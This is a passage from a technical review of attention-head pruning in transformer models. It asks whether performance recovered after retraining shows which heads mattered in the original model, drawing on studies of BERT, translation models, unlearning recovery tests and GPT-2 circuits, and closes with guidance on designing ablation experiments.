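Prasanna and colleagues tested each subnetwork straight after pruning and again after retraining. They retrained it by resetting the remaining parts to BERT's pre-trained weights and fine-tuning them again on the same task. The table's arrows run from the score before retraining to the score after it. Scores are accuracy for MNLI (short for MultiNLI), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and SST-2 (whether a film review is positive), and correlation with human ratings for STS-B (how similar two sentences are). The average leaves out WNLI, where even the full model did worse than always giving the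 same answer.

| Subnetwork | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | STS-B | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Good | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.74 → 0.76 |
| Random | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.89 | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| Bad | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.62 → 0.86 | 0.32 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.69 |

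Before retraining, performance depends heavily on which parts remain. Retraining shrinks the average gap between the good and bad subnetworks by about 70% and closes it on MNLI. A researcher who saw only the retrained MNLI scores would conclude that the choice of heads makes no difference, although it made a 16-point difference before retraining.

However, the bad subnetworks also contain many good heads. On MNLI about 95 of the 144 heads survived on average, so a bad subnetwork of that size contains the 49 discarded heads and about 46 good ones. Prasanna and colleagues ran a stricter version with much smaller subnetworks, each containing about a quarter of the model's weights on MNLI. The good one contained only the heads and blocks that had survived with all five seeds, and the bad one contained those least likely to survive. Straight after pruning, the good one scored 0.34 on MNLI and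 the bad one 0.32, no better than always guessing the most common answer. After retraining they scored 0.76 and 0.77.

On six of the nine tasks, the small bad subnetworks did nearly as well as the small good ones after retraining, but on the other three the gaps were large. On STS-B, for example, the good subnetwork scored 0.80 and the bad one 0.13. On CoLA, which tests judgements of grammaticality, they scored 0.49 and 0.13. So for some tasks, the gradient scores did identify parts that the model could not easily replace through retraining.

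### How much of the recovery comes from pre-training

A pruned network may do well after retraining because its surviving weights still hold useful knowledge, or because the task is easy enough for almost any network to learn. To distinguish these explanations, Prasanna and colleagues gave BERT random weights, pruned it at random to the size of the larger bad subnetworks and fine-tuned it in the same way. On average, this network scored 15 points lower than the bad subnetworks that started from pre-trained weights.

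The results behind this average differ widely between tasks. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, the random network scored 0.78 and the bad subnetwork 0.81. An older type of network with no transformer layers reached 0.85, so recovery on QQP provides almost no evidence about what is inside BERT. On MNLI, the random network reached 0.63 and the bad subnetwork 0.80, which suggests that the surviving weights contributed a good deal.

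Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the tasks are simply easy, partly because of the attention patterns in the heads that survived pruning. They trained a small image classifier to sort pictures of attention weights into five categories, such as attention to neighbouring tokens or to punctuation. Only the leftover category, with no simple pattern, could reflect complex relations between words. The correlation between surviving with every seed and falling into that category was 0.015, or 0.025 when they also took into account the size of the vectors each head reads.

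This is good evidence that the surviving heads are not the ones with the most linguistic attention, but weak evidence that they do nothing specific. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token has a very simple attention pattern, but induction heads depend on such a head.

The surviving heads also varied between runs. Across the five seeds, Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when all runs agree, was between 0.15 and 0.32. The runs used the same pre-trained weights but different starting weights for the small output layer that BERT needs for each task. Prasanna and colleagues attribute the variation to the importance scores, which are similarly low for most heads at any pruning step, so the procedure could remove any of those heads with about equal success. One run's list of removable heads is therefore one of many possible lists.

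### Random removal against removal by importance

*On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* (Budhraja, Pande and colleagues, 2020) tested whether knowing which heads are important helps with pruning. The researchers trained translation models with 144 heads, removed heads at random, fine-tuned for 30 epochs, and averaged the results over three random choices of heads. The full English–Russian model scored 29.09 BLEU. The pruned versions scored 29.38 with half of the heads removed, 28.22 with 75% removed, and 27.47 with one head left in each attention layer.

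To compare the effects of pruning more and less important heads, Budhraja and colleagues removed the same number of heads in two ways. One kept most of the heads in the locations that Voita and colleagues had found to matter more, and the other removed most of them. Those locations are the lower layers of encoder and decoder self-attention and the upper layers of encoder-decoder attention.

| Heads removed | Important locations spared | Important locations emptied |
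|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Sparing the important locations was better in three cases and worse in two, never by more than 0.40 BLEU. Scores from different random choices typically varied by about 0.2.

Budhraja and colleagues conclude that interpreting heads gives little help in deciding which ones to prune. That is a fair conclusion for an engineer who plans to retrain anyway. But the paper reports scores only after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the heads in the pruned locations were unimportant in the trained model. Fine-tuning may have hidden a large difference, as it did for random subnetworks of BERT, which were 15 points behind the good ones before retraining and about 2.5 points behind afterwards. The test also concerns locations, so it can't rule out that a few particular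 heads are hard to replace.

Some of the gains probably come from the extra training. The model with 25% of its heads pruned scored 0.50 BLEU higher than the full model, but the paper does not report whether the full model also received the 30 extra epochs.

In BERT, it did matter which layers the heads were removed from. Budhraja and colleagues removed heads from the pre-trained model and then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on four GLUE tasks. Removing half of the heads at random lowered average accuracy from 89.9% to 89.0%, and removing 90% lowered it to 82.9%. But when they removed all the heads from whole layers, removing them from middle layers was worse than removing them from the same number of layers at the top and bottom in 14 of 16 comparisons. On QNLI, accuracy was 90.2% with the heads removed from every other layer and 87.4% with them removed from the top six layers.

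They also measured how much each remaining head's weights changed during fine-tuning. After they removed all the heads from some layers, the average change in any two remaining layers differed by less than 10%, so they inferred that the remaining heads compensate about equally. This is doubtful because the size of a weight change doesn't show what a head has learned to do, and much of the change comes from learning the task itself. Researchers would need to test the heads directly after retraining to find where a function has moved.

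### The same mask with and without training

The most informative experiments apply the same mask twice, once to a finished model and once with training. *Picking the Underused Heads* did this with BART-large, fine-tuned to summarise chat conversations. It ranked the heads in each layer by gradient score and masked either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones. Its results are given in ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human summaries on a scale from 0 to 100. The table also includes one of the small BERT subnetworks and the FLAP model of Xu and colleagues. In both, pruning also removed feed-forward blocks or parts of them.

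| Model and score | What the mask removes | Full model | Mask, no training | Mask and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, ROUGE-L | Highest-ranked heads | 49.69 | 48.04 | 49.14 |
| BART-large, ROUGE-L | Lowest-ranked heads | 49.69 | 49.46 | 49.73 |
| BERT, MNLI accuracy | All but the small bad subnetwork | 84% | 32% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B architecture, eight benchmarks | 12 of 32 heads per layer and over half of each feed-forward block | 68.6% | 48.6% | 67.0% (50 billion tokens), 70.7% (500 billion) |

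In every row, training removes most or all of the loss from pruning. For BART's highest-ranked heads, the loss falls from 1.65 to 0.55, and this comparison is fairer than most because the full model had the same amount of fine-tuning. After training, the model still did slightly worse without the highest-ranked heads than without the lowest-ranked ones. The gain of 0.04 from removing the lowest-ranked heads is too small to interpret without repeated runs.

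The rows also show that the score after training is a poor predictor of the damage before it. Without training, the highest-ranked heads of BART look moderately important, and the parts removed from BERT look indispensable. After training, both pruned models score within a few points of their full versions.

The experiments start training from different points. The BART model learned to summarise with the heads already masked, and the BERT subnetwork was reset to its pre-trained weights before learning the task again. Only the Llama model continued training from the damaged state. The BART and BERT experiments therefore test whether a model can learn a task without certain heads, which may be easier than repairing a model that already relied on them.

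A recovered score can also hide changes in behaviour. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 whole attention layers from five trained language models, including Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B, without retraining them. Accuracy often held up. Llama-2 7B, for instance, scored 76.5% on a set of yes-or-no questions without eight of its 32 attention layers, against 77.7% with all of them. But two other properties often got worse, sometimes while accuracy stayed the same: calibration, meaning how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and how accurately standard explanation methods pick out the words the model relies on. Retraining only for accuracy could well leave such changes in place even when the score recovers.

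### Remove-and-retrain on input features

Researchers who study images have debated the same question about pixels. Many methods are meant to show which pixels a classifier relies on, and the obvious test is to delete those pixels and see whether accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy may fall only because the classifier was never trained on images with missing pixels. They proposed remove-and-retrain, in which the researcher replaces the supposedly important pixels with an average colour in all training and test images, then trains a new classifier from random weights on the modified training images.

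ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection. When a random 90% of pixels were replaced, its accuracy without retraining fell to 0.5%. Classifiers that Hooker and colleagues trained on the altered images reached 63.53%.

They then compared importance methods by how far accuracy fell after retraining. The basic methods did no better than choosing pixels at random, and only some methods that combine many noisy estimates did clearly better. This shows that the pixels picked by the basic methods were replaceable, because a new classifier could do about as well with the others. It doesn't show that the original classifier ignored them.

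Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one whose explanation they are testing. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative. If it doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or the rest of the image may have contained the same information.

Their own artificial example shows the difference between use and replaceability very clearly. Each data point has 16 features

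x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10

and the model must say whether z is positive. Here η is a random disturbance common to all 16 features, and ε is separate noise for each one. Only four entries of a are not zero, so only four features carry any information about z. Removing the other 12 without retraining soon hurts accuracy, while retraining on the remaining features prevents any loss. Hooker and colleagues treat the drop without retraining as a false alarm.

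But the original model does use those 12 features. They contain the disturbance η without z, so the best linear model gives them weight to estimate η and subtract it from the four informative ones. Removing them leaves part of the disturbance in place, and accuracy falls. After retraining, the model cancels the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with one another. Pruning without retraining therefore shows that the original model depended on the 12 features, while pruning with retraining shows that a new model can do without them. An attention head that cancels noise left by other heads would behave the same way.

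The main reply to Hooker and colleagues, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), reports that their benchmark has a persistent bias towards blurry importance maps. The paper's argument uses the data processing inequality, which implies that altering a map without using the model can't add information about the model. If blurring a map improves its score, the benchmark must be measuring something other than that information.

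This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. A blurry map marks whole patches for removal, so the retrained classifier can't fill in the missing pixels from those beside them. Similarly, a ranking of heads could look good because it removes heads together with their substitutes.

### Relearning or reconnection

When a pruned model recovers, the cause may be relearning, in which training rebuilds the lost ability from the training data, or reconnection, in which the ability survived in the remaining weights and training only made it usable again. For example, if a head's output normally determines which fact a later feed-forward block recalls, the block still stores the fact after the head is pruned. Training another head to send that signal would make the fact usable again.

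Restoring a connection should take fewer steps than learning from nothing, but recovery speed is hard to interpret without a reliable baseline. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They study unlearning, which tries to make a language model forget dangerous knowledge. Other researchers had measured its success by how many training steps bring the knowledge back, but no particular number of steps separates hidden knowledge from knowledge that is gone. Some methods also slow fine-tuning on purpose, so slow recovery is not evidence of removal either.

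After a little training, Xu and colleagues' pruned model was well ahead of a network of the same shape trained from random weights for equally long, so it had clearly inherited something. But a network that already represents words well can also learn a new skill quickly, so this early lead doesn't prove that the skill survived pruning. In the ALiBi models described earlier, heads that researchers had reset to new weights were working after a few minutes of training.

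A test that limits how much the model can learn is more convincing than one that times its recovery. Liu and Liu restored about 70% of the lost accuracy by choosing eight scale factors, each from 11 possible values. Those choices contain at most 28 bits of information, far too few to teach a model school maths, so the recovered ability must already have been in the weights.

Deeb and Roger instead control what the model can learn from the data. They take a set of facts that the model should have forgotten and split it into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing the facts in T is no help in guessing those in V. They retrain the model on T and test it on V. If the answers in V come back, the training data can't have taught them, so the weights must still have held them. The measure is

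recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

The original model gets the same training, so the denominator serves as the tuned unpruned control.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The facts included dangerous technical knowledge and the years of historical events. The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pre-training, so the methods mostly hid the facts instead of removing them. For invented birth years that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning, the rate was below 35% with two of the three methods.

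Two checks support the design. A model that had never seen the invented birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not much better than guessing among four options. Deeb and Roger also built a model with hidden knowledge of the birth years. They taught it the years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress them, so the first half still held the facts. Accuracy on the suppressed years was 35% and rose to 83% after retraining.

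The same design would work for a pruned model. Suppose a model has learned the birth years of 1,000 invented people. A researcher removes some heads, accuracy collapses, and the researcher then fine-tunes the model on 800 of the people. If the model recovers the birth years of the other 200, that would show that the remaining weights stored them and the removed heads did not. The heads may still have been essential in the original model, for example by carrying the person's name to the position where the model looks up the year.

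If only the 800 facts come back, the evidence is less clear. Pruning the heads may have removed the other 200, or the model may need retraining on each fact separately to recover it. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail when each fact is hidden in a different place in the model.

Skills are harder to test than facts. A model trained to choose the right name in some sentences learns a rule that also works in others, so success on new sentences could come from either relearning or reconnection. Deeb and Roger note the same problem with coding, where it is hard to find two sets of tasks that share nothing. Most claims about attention heads concern skills, such as copying, agreement or tracking names, so recovery alone can't distinguish relearning from reconnection in these cases.

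### When the score does not come back

If a pruned model still performs worse after retraining, that is somewhat better evidence that the heads mattered than a drop measured without retraining. Retraining removes much of the mismatch that inflates the drop when heads are removed from a finished model, so the remaining drop is more likely to reflect something the heads supplied. But the result shows only that the model did not learn to replace them during this retraining.

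A loss that seems permanent may only mean that the retraining budget was too short. Xu and colleagues' pruned model could have seemed permanently damaged after 50 billion tokens of retraining, but more training took it past the original full model. The training settings matter as much as the length. Deeb and Roger also tested a model trained with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, it recovered as well as the original model did with the same search.

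Scores can also drop after retraining by chance. On STS-B, the good BERT subnetwork scored 0.80 before retraining and 0.75 after it, with a standard deviation of 0.23 over the five seeds. Retraining probably did not damage the subnetwork on every run. BERT runs occasionally fail almost completely, and one or two such failures would be enough to lower the average.

Prasanna and colleagues trained the bad subnetworks for six epochs instead of three, and the average score went from 0.682 to 0.679, so three epochs were probably enough for that method and those data. The lack of improvement doesn't prove that these subnetworks can't learn the task, because more epochs on a small dataset can lead to memorising the examples.

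Even a loss that persists after fine-tuning may have little to do with which heads were removed. A network with only 14 of its 144 heads left will struggle with many tasks, whichever 14 they are. The small BERT subnetworks on STS-B are more informative, because the good and bad ones had the same size and training but scored 0.80 and 0.13. This is evidence that the good subnetworks contained something the bad ones could not learn within the training budget. But whole feed-forward blocks also differed between them, so the result doesn't show that the heads were responsible.

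## Do the heads that survive retraining show what mattered in the original model?

If a pruned model regains its score after retraining, that does not show which heads mattered in the original model. The surviving heads might show this, if training removes the least useful heads first. Voita and colleagues interpreted their results this way. They found that the last heads removed from their translation models had recognisable functions, such as attending to the previous word or to a verb's subject, and concluded that specialised heads contribute most to the model's performance.

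### Sorting the heads before pruning

Their models translated from English into Russian, German or French. Each had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with 48 heads for each type of attention (encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder). The pruning experiments used two English–Russian models. One was trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition, and the other on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles.

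Before pruning, Voita and colleagues labelled the encoder heads by where their largest attention weight falls. A positional head puts it on the same adjacent position, either just before or just after, at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head puts it on a word in a particular grammatical relation at least 10% more often than a rule that always picks the most common distance for that relation. In the subtitle model, the best head for finding a verb's subject succeeded 77% of the time, against 45% for the rule. For adjectives and the nouns they modify, the best heads scored 81% against the rule's 80%, so none qualified. They gave a third label to a single head in the first layer that attends to rare words.

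They also estimated how much each head contributes, using a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the most likely next word and divides that score backwards through the network. A neuron u receives the relevance

r_u = Σ_z (W_uz u / Σ_v W_vz v) r_z

where z runs over the neurons that u feeds into, v over all the inputs to z, and W holds the connecting weights. If a neuron's value of 8 is the sum of 6 from one input and 2 from another, the first input gets three-quarters of its relevance. A head's relevance is the sum over its neurons, as a share of the total for its layer. In every layer, a few heads received far more than the rest. These were largely the positional heads, and the rare-word head ranked first in its layer.

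### Pruning the encoder

Voita and colleagues then attached a random gate, of the kind described earlier, to each of the 48 encoder heads. Starting from the finished model, they trained the gates and the encoder's weights together, with a penalty on open gates. They froze the decoder's weights so that the decoder could not take over the functions of pruned encoder heads.

On WMT, a model with 10 encoder heads scored within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. Four heads can occupy at most four of the six encoder layers, so at least two layers no longer moved any information between positions.

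Voita and colleagues labelled the surviving heads of the subtitle model in the same way as before. With 17 heads left, every role they had found in the full model was still present. As the number fell further, the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed.

Freezing the decoder makes the surviving heads more informative than they would be after ordinary retraining. The decoder still works best with the kind of encoder output it was trained on, so retraining has to preserve the information the decoder uses. If heads that track subjects and objects survive, the decoder probably needs that information. But one encoder head can still take over another's role during retraining.

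### Evidence that specialised heads did the work

The relevance scores are the best support for the conclusion, because Voita and colleagues computed them on the original model, before any pruning or retraining. Two different methods therefore point to the same kinds of heads. The comparison is rough, though. Each score is a share within a layer, so the scores can't rank heads in different layers against each other, and the method ignores the network's non-linear steps. The paper also gives no figure for how closely the relevance ranking matches the order of pruning.

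A second argument comes from a separate experiment in which Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads. For each pruned model, they also trained a new model from random weights with the same number of heads in the same layers. The table shows BLEU scores and lists the remaining heads in the order encoder, decoder, encoder-decoder.

| Data and full model's score | Heads left | Pruned from the trained model | Trained from scratch | Difference |
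|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 29.6 | 14 / 31 / 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 | 0.15 |
| | 12 / 21 / 25 | 29.36 | 28.95 | 0.41 |
| | 8 / 13 / 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 | 0.50 |
| | 5 / 9 / 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 | 0.49 |
| OpenSubtitles, 32.4 | 27 / 31 / 46 | 32.24 | 32.23 | 0.01 |
| | 13 / 17 / 31 | 32.23 | 31.98 | 0.25 |
| | 6 / 9 / 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 | 0.43 |

The pruned model performed better than the small model trained from scratch in every comparison, and the gap generally grew as the number of heads fell. Voita and colleagues infer that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts training with few heads. The pruned models kept something from the original model that the small models did not learn.

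But what the pruned models inherited from the full model may not be in the surviving heads. They also kept its feed-forward blocks and word vectors, and they benefited from its training as well as their own. Resetting only the surviving heads to random weights and training again would show how much those heads contributed, but Voita and colleagues did not do this.

Budhraja and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of heads explains only part of the pruned model's lead over one trained from scratch. They removed 75% of the heads at random from an English–Russian model of the same size as Voita and colleagues', and after retraining it scored 0.87 BLEU below the full model. Voita and colleagues' learned selection of the same number of heads (the third row of the table) scored 0.54 below, and a model trained from scratch with that layout scored 1.04 below. The comparison is rough because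 the two studies trained their own full models, whose scores differ by about half a point. If it holds, choosing the heads well adds about a third of a BLEU point after retraining. That is some support for the idea that particular heads matter, but it hardly suggests that translation depends only on a few specialised heads.

The WMT model trained from scratch with 26 of 144 heads lost only about 1.2 BLEU, so a network with few heads can learn most of this task without inheriting weights from the original model. This is another reason to be cautious about treating the heads that survive retraining as the ones that mattered originally.

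### Heads that change jobs

Voita and colleagues report that some functions "drift" when few heads remain. Positional heads start to track grammatical relations, and some heads end up with more than one label. A head with a syntactic role in the pruned model may therefore not have had that role in the original.

This makes it ambiguous to say that specialised heads are pruned last. Suppose that 16 of the 48 encoder heads have a role in the full model, and that 10 heads survive pruning, all with a role. Training may have kept 10 of the original 16. Or it may have kept heads regardless of role, in which case only three or four would have started with one and the rest would have acquired theirs during pruning. The final labels would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires each survivor's label before pruning as well as after, but Voita and colleagues present the survivors grouped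 by role. Their result with 17 heads is safer, because they describe drift only in models with fewer heads.

Wen and colleagues generalize the objection in an appendix. They start from two findings that seem to conflict. In 2019, Kovaleva and colleagues found that the head whose removal did the most harm in each layer usually did not have an interpretable attention pattern. In Voita and colleagues' study, most of the surviving heads were interpretable. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the studies measured the two kinds of importance described earlier, since the first kept all other heads fixed and the second let them adapt.

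They see merit in pruning both with and without retraining. Normal training never requires a model to work with one head missing, so it may be more natural to treat a group of heads as doing a job together and let the group readjust when it loses a member. But if the heads change a great deal while they readjust, researchers can no longer match the surviving heads unambiguously to the original ones. Findings about the survivors' importance or interpretability then may not apply to the heads in the original model.

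Wen and colleagues argue this but leave the experiments to future work, so they don't show that the match broke down in Voita and colleagues' models. The drift is evidence that it did for some heads, at least under heavy pruning. The surviving heads show which jobs a small encoder needs for translation. They show what mattered in the original model only if the heads that do these jobs after pruning also did them before.

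The labels are also open to doubt, because they describe where a head attends and not what it writes. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers to copy strings of brackets. Each token is already at its own position in the residual stream, so the task needs no attention to other positions. One four-layer model was over 96% accurate, yet one of its layers attended to closing brackets and another avoided one type of bracket. Neither pattern had anything to do with copying. A head that attends to a verb's subject could likewise contribute little. For the heads in the translation models, survival under a penalty on open gates is some evidence that they do contribute, since training usually closes the gate of a head that contributes nothing.

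A head can also change what it does while its weights stay the same. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of the feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small without retraining. All 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit were still in place, but the share of test sentences on which the model preferred the right name fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. The name movers' combined contribution went from positive to negative and shrank to about 31% of its original size. After pruning, head 9.9 put 60% of its attention on the wrong name and 12% on the right one.

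The name movers still copied whatever name they attended to, but the residual stream now directed them to the wrong one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the loss of the largest neurons, which they believe encode names and positions. That explanation is doubtful because they describe removing the neurons with the smallest weights, but the reversal does not depend on it. A head's function depends on what earlier parts of the model write to the residual stream, so any pruning that removes or retrains those parts can change what the head does.

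### Encoder-decoder heads with and without retraining

Michel and colleagues also pruned a translation model one type of attention at a time, without retraining. The model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of either its encoder or its decoder self-attention heads left. Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads caused what they call "catastrophic" damage. Voita and colleagues removed 36 of their model's 48 encoder-decoder heads (75%), along with 43 encoder heads and 39 decoder self-attention heads, and lost 0.7 BLEU in total.

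It is tempting to credit retraining with the whole difference, but the experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Voita and colleagues | Michel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English–Russian | English–French |
| Heads of each type | 48 (6 layers of 8) | 96 (6 layers of 16) |
| Full model's score | 29.6 BLEU | 36.05 BLEU |
| Types of attention pruned | All three together | One at a time |
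| Choice of heads | Gates learned in training | Gradient score |
| Other weights | Trained during pruning | Unchanged |

The models were also trained and tested on different data, so a BLEU point in one study is not equivalent to a point in the other. The method of choosing heads may matter a good deal, because learned gates can respond to interactions between heads that the gradient score misses. A better selection might have allowed Michel and colleagues to remove more heads without retraining.

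Retraining is still probably the main reason the two results differ. Michel and colleagues' model began to collapse with nearly 40 encoder-decoder heads left, while Voita and colleagues' model worked with 12. A direct test would apply the final gates from Voita and colleagues' model to its original weights. The gap between the resulting score and 28.90 would show how much the training had repaired, but the paper does not report that score.

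The two studies' results agree on where heads matter most. Voita and colleagues found that training removed encoder heads first and encoder-decoder heads last, and that the encoder-decoder heads it kept were mostly in the higher layers. Michel and colleagues did the most damage when they reduced the last encoder-decoder layer to one head. The studies used different models, and only Voita and colleagues kept training the remaining weights. So the claim that translation depends heavily on the upper encoder-decoder layers is better supported than any claim about an individual surviving head.

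### Where removed functions go

Later work has tracked functions through training more closely. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons instead of heads. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked its neurons by how much each one's response to place names differed from its response to other words, removed the top half, and retrained the model.

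Lo and colleagues scored the model by F1, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its finds that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after pruning, then rose to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining and 0.928 after eight. They found that before pruning, 22% of the neurons that responded most to place names were in the last layer and 14% were in layer 4. After retraining, the figures were 9% and 20%, adjusted for the number of neurons left in each layer.

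Some of this shift probably follows from the pruning itself, because removing the most responsive neurons, many of them in the last layer, necessarily moves other layers up the ranking. The behaviour of single neurons is more convincing evidence. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded most to a mixture of words including "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs, it responded most to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", followed by "Bronze" and "Egyptian". It had taken on a new function and kept part of the old one, much like the positional heads that began to track syntax.

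Lo and colleagues found that the neurons that picked up place names tended to be ones that had already responded to similar words. They caution that the scores vary too widely for a firm conclusion. If heads behave the same way, heads that already do something similar would take over a removed head's work.

Their results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret. Removing the neurons that responded most to place names lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking evidently missed the neurons this model depended on most, so the function that reappeared in other neurons may not have been the one that mattered.

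The importance of a head can also shift without any pruning. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed heads at successive stages of a small language model's training and tested how well the model distinguished the meanings of ambiguous words. Removing head 1 of layer 3 hurt performance early in training, while removing head 2 of the same layer hurt it later. Heads that do nothing can also gain a function, as the reset heads did in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*. A head that survives pruning with retraining could likewise have become important only during retraining.

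Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, examined heads in GPT-2 small before and after fine-tuning on the indirect-object task. They removed no heads before the training, so the study can't show where a pruned head's work goes, but it shows how much training can change a head's role. After three epochs, the average logit difference had risen from about 3.5 to 11.6. Most of the increase came from heads already in the circuit, which did their old jobs more strongly. About 2.2 points of the new circuit's score came from additional parts that had taken on similar roles. Head 10.10, one of the backups, behaved like a name mover after fine-tuning, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

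Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on deliberately wrong sentences, in which the answer was the repeated name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"). After five epochs the logit difference was −11.06, and the outputs of two of the best-understood heads in any language model had reversed. Head 9.9, a name mover, now raised the repeated name's score and lowered the other name's. Head 11.10, which had been lowering the correct name's score, lowered the repeated name's score instead.

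They then trained the damaged model on correct sentences, and the heads returned to their original roles, often more strongly than before. The original weights seem to leave a tendency that training on the old task restores. This supports Voita and colleagues' case, because their models kept training on translation throughout the pruning, which would have done little to push a surviving head out of a useful role. The support is weaker at the heaviest pruning, where Voita and colleagues saw the drift, because the few remaining heads had to take over the work of the removed heads, which no head in GPT-2 had to do.

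## How should a study be designed to show what a head does?

Retraining changes the heads that researchers want to understand, so they should learn as much as they can from the original model before training anything. The steps below follow that order and use an invented example, a language model in which one head, H, seems to carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb, so that the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is".

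### Before removing anything

The researcher first writes down the claim. "H matters for agreement" is too vague to test, because it could mean that the model's output depends on H or that no other head could learn H's work, which need different experiments. A testable version would be "In this model, at the last word before the verb, H attends to the subject and writes something that raises the score of the matching verb form." Each part of that claim could be false on its own. Someone who only wants to know whether a smaller model could learn agreement can skip to the retraining, since that question isn't about the original model.

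The claim should also state how small a drop must be to count as no effect. Otherwise a researcher who finds a half-point drop can call it negligible or substantial, whichever suits the argument.

The data must include sentences that require the function. For agreement, these are sentences in which the noun nearest the verb has the wrong number, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". In "The keys are", the model could succeed by looking at the previous word. The data should also include text that does not need the function, such as the same sentences with a verb that has only one form ("fell"). If removing H does as much harm there, the damage is general and is little evidence that H handles agreement. The intact model must also do the comparison task well, which GPT-2 small did not do with the sums Huang gave it.

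The researcher then chooses heads on one set of sentences and tests them on another, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, so that heads don't look important by chance.

### Removals in the original model

Before the first removal, the researcher records what H attends to and what it writes on both kinds of sentence. The researcher uses these records to test the parts of the claim that accuracy can't test, and will need them again after retraining.

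The researcher then removes H by replacing its output with at least two different values in turn, for example its average output and its output on the same sentence with a singular subject. If the resulting drops in performance differ widely, much of the largest drop may come from the replacement itself.

The next step is to remove random heads in the same way, because losing any head can do some harm. In Pythia-2.8B, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's optimiser removed 396 of 1,024 heads and perplexity improved from 7.56 to 7.32, while removing 396 random heads raised it to 18.30. The choice of heads therefore matters a great deal, but this control matched only the number of heads, so it can't show whether the difference came from the particular heads or just from the layers they were in.

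The number of random draws also limits what the control can show. Even if removing the chosen heads does more harm than removing any of k random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(k + 1). Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro averaged five draws, which would give a p-value of 0.17 at best. It takes 19 draws to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

A matched control doesn't always exist. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied groups of connected heads that include induction heads. In Pythia-2.8B, one such group has 443 heads and includes more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers have too few other heads for a control of the same size. The best layer-matched control shared 222 heads with the group and destroyed 90.5% of the ability under study. With a control like that, a researcher can't attribute the ability to the group and would have to make a claim about fewer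 heads.

If removing H does little, the researcher searches for backup heads and removes them together with H. One way to search is conditional co-ablation, and a simpler way is to look for heads that write more to the right answer after H is removed. In GPT-2 small, the simpler method found the documented backups slightly more reliably (AUC 0.971, against 0.941 for conditional co-ablation). But Gong and colleagues point out that it closely resembles the method researchers originally used to identify those backups, so the comparison is biased towards it. It also needs a task with a known right answer.

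Any search for heads whose removal hurts performance will find some, even if they have nothing to do with H. A fair control therefore repeats the search from a random head in H's layer and removes the heads it finds.

A study that removes H and its backups together should also remove H alone and the backups alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* did this kind of comparison, removing five induction heads, the rest of their group, and the whole group in separate tests. In four models, the effects of the two partial removals added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. Heads that work in sequence would produce this pattern, because removing either part of the sequence does most of the damage. With backups, the separate effects add up to much less than the joint effect.

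### Retraining and looking again

The researcher retrains only at this stage, on a copy of the model with H and its backups still removed. By then, they have all the evidence about the original model, including the drop in performance before retraining, which is needed to interpret the recovery.

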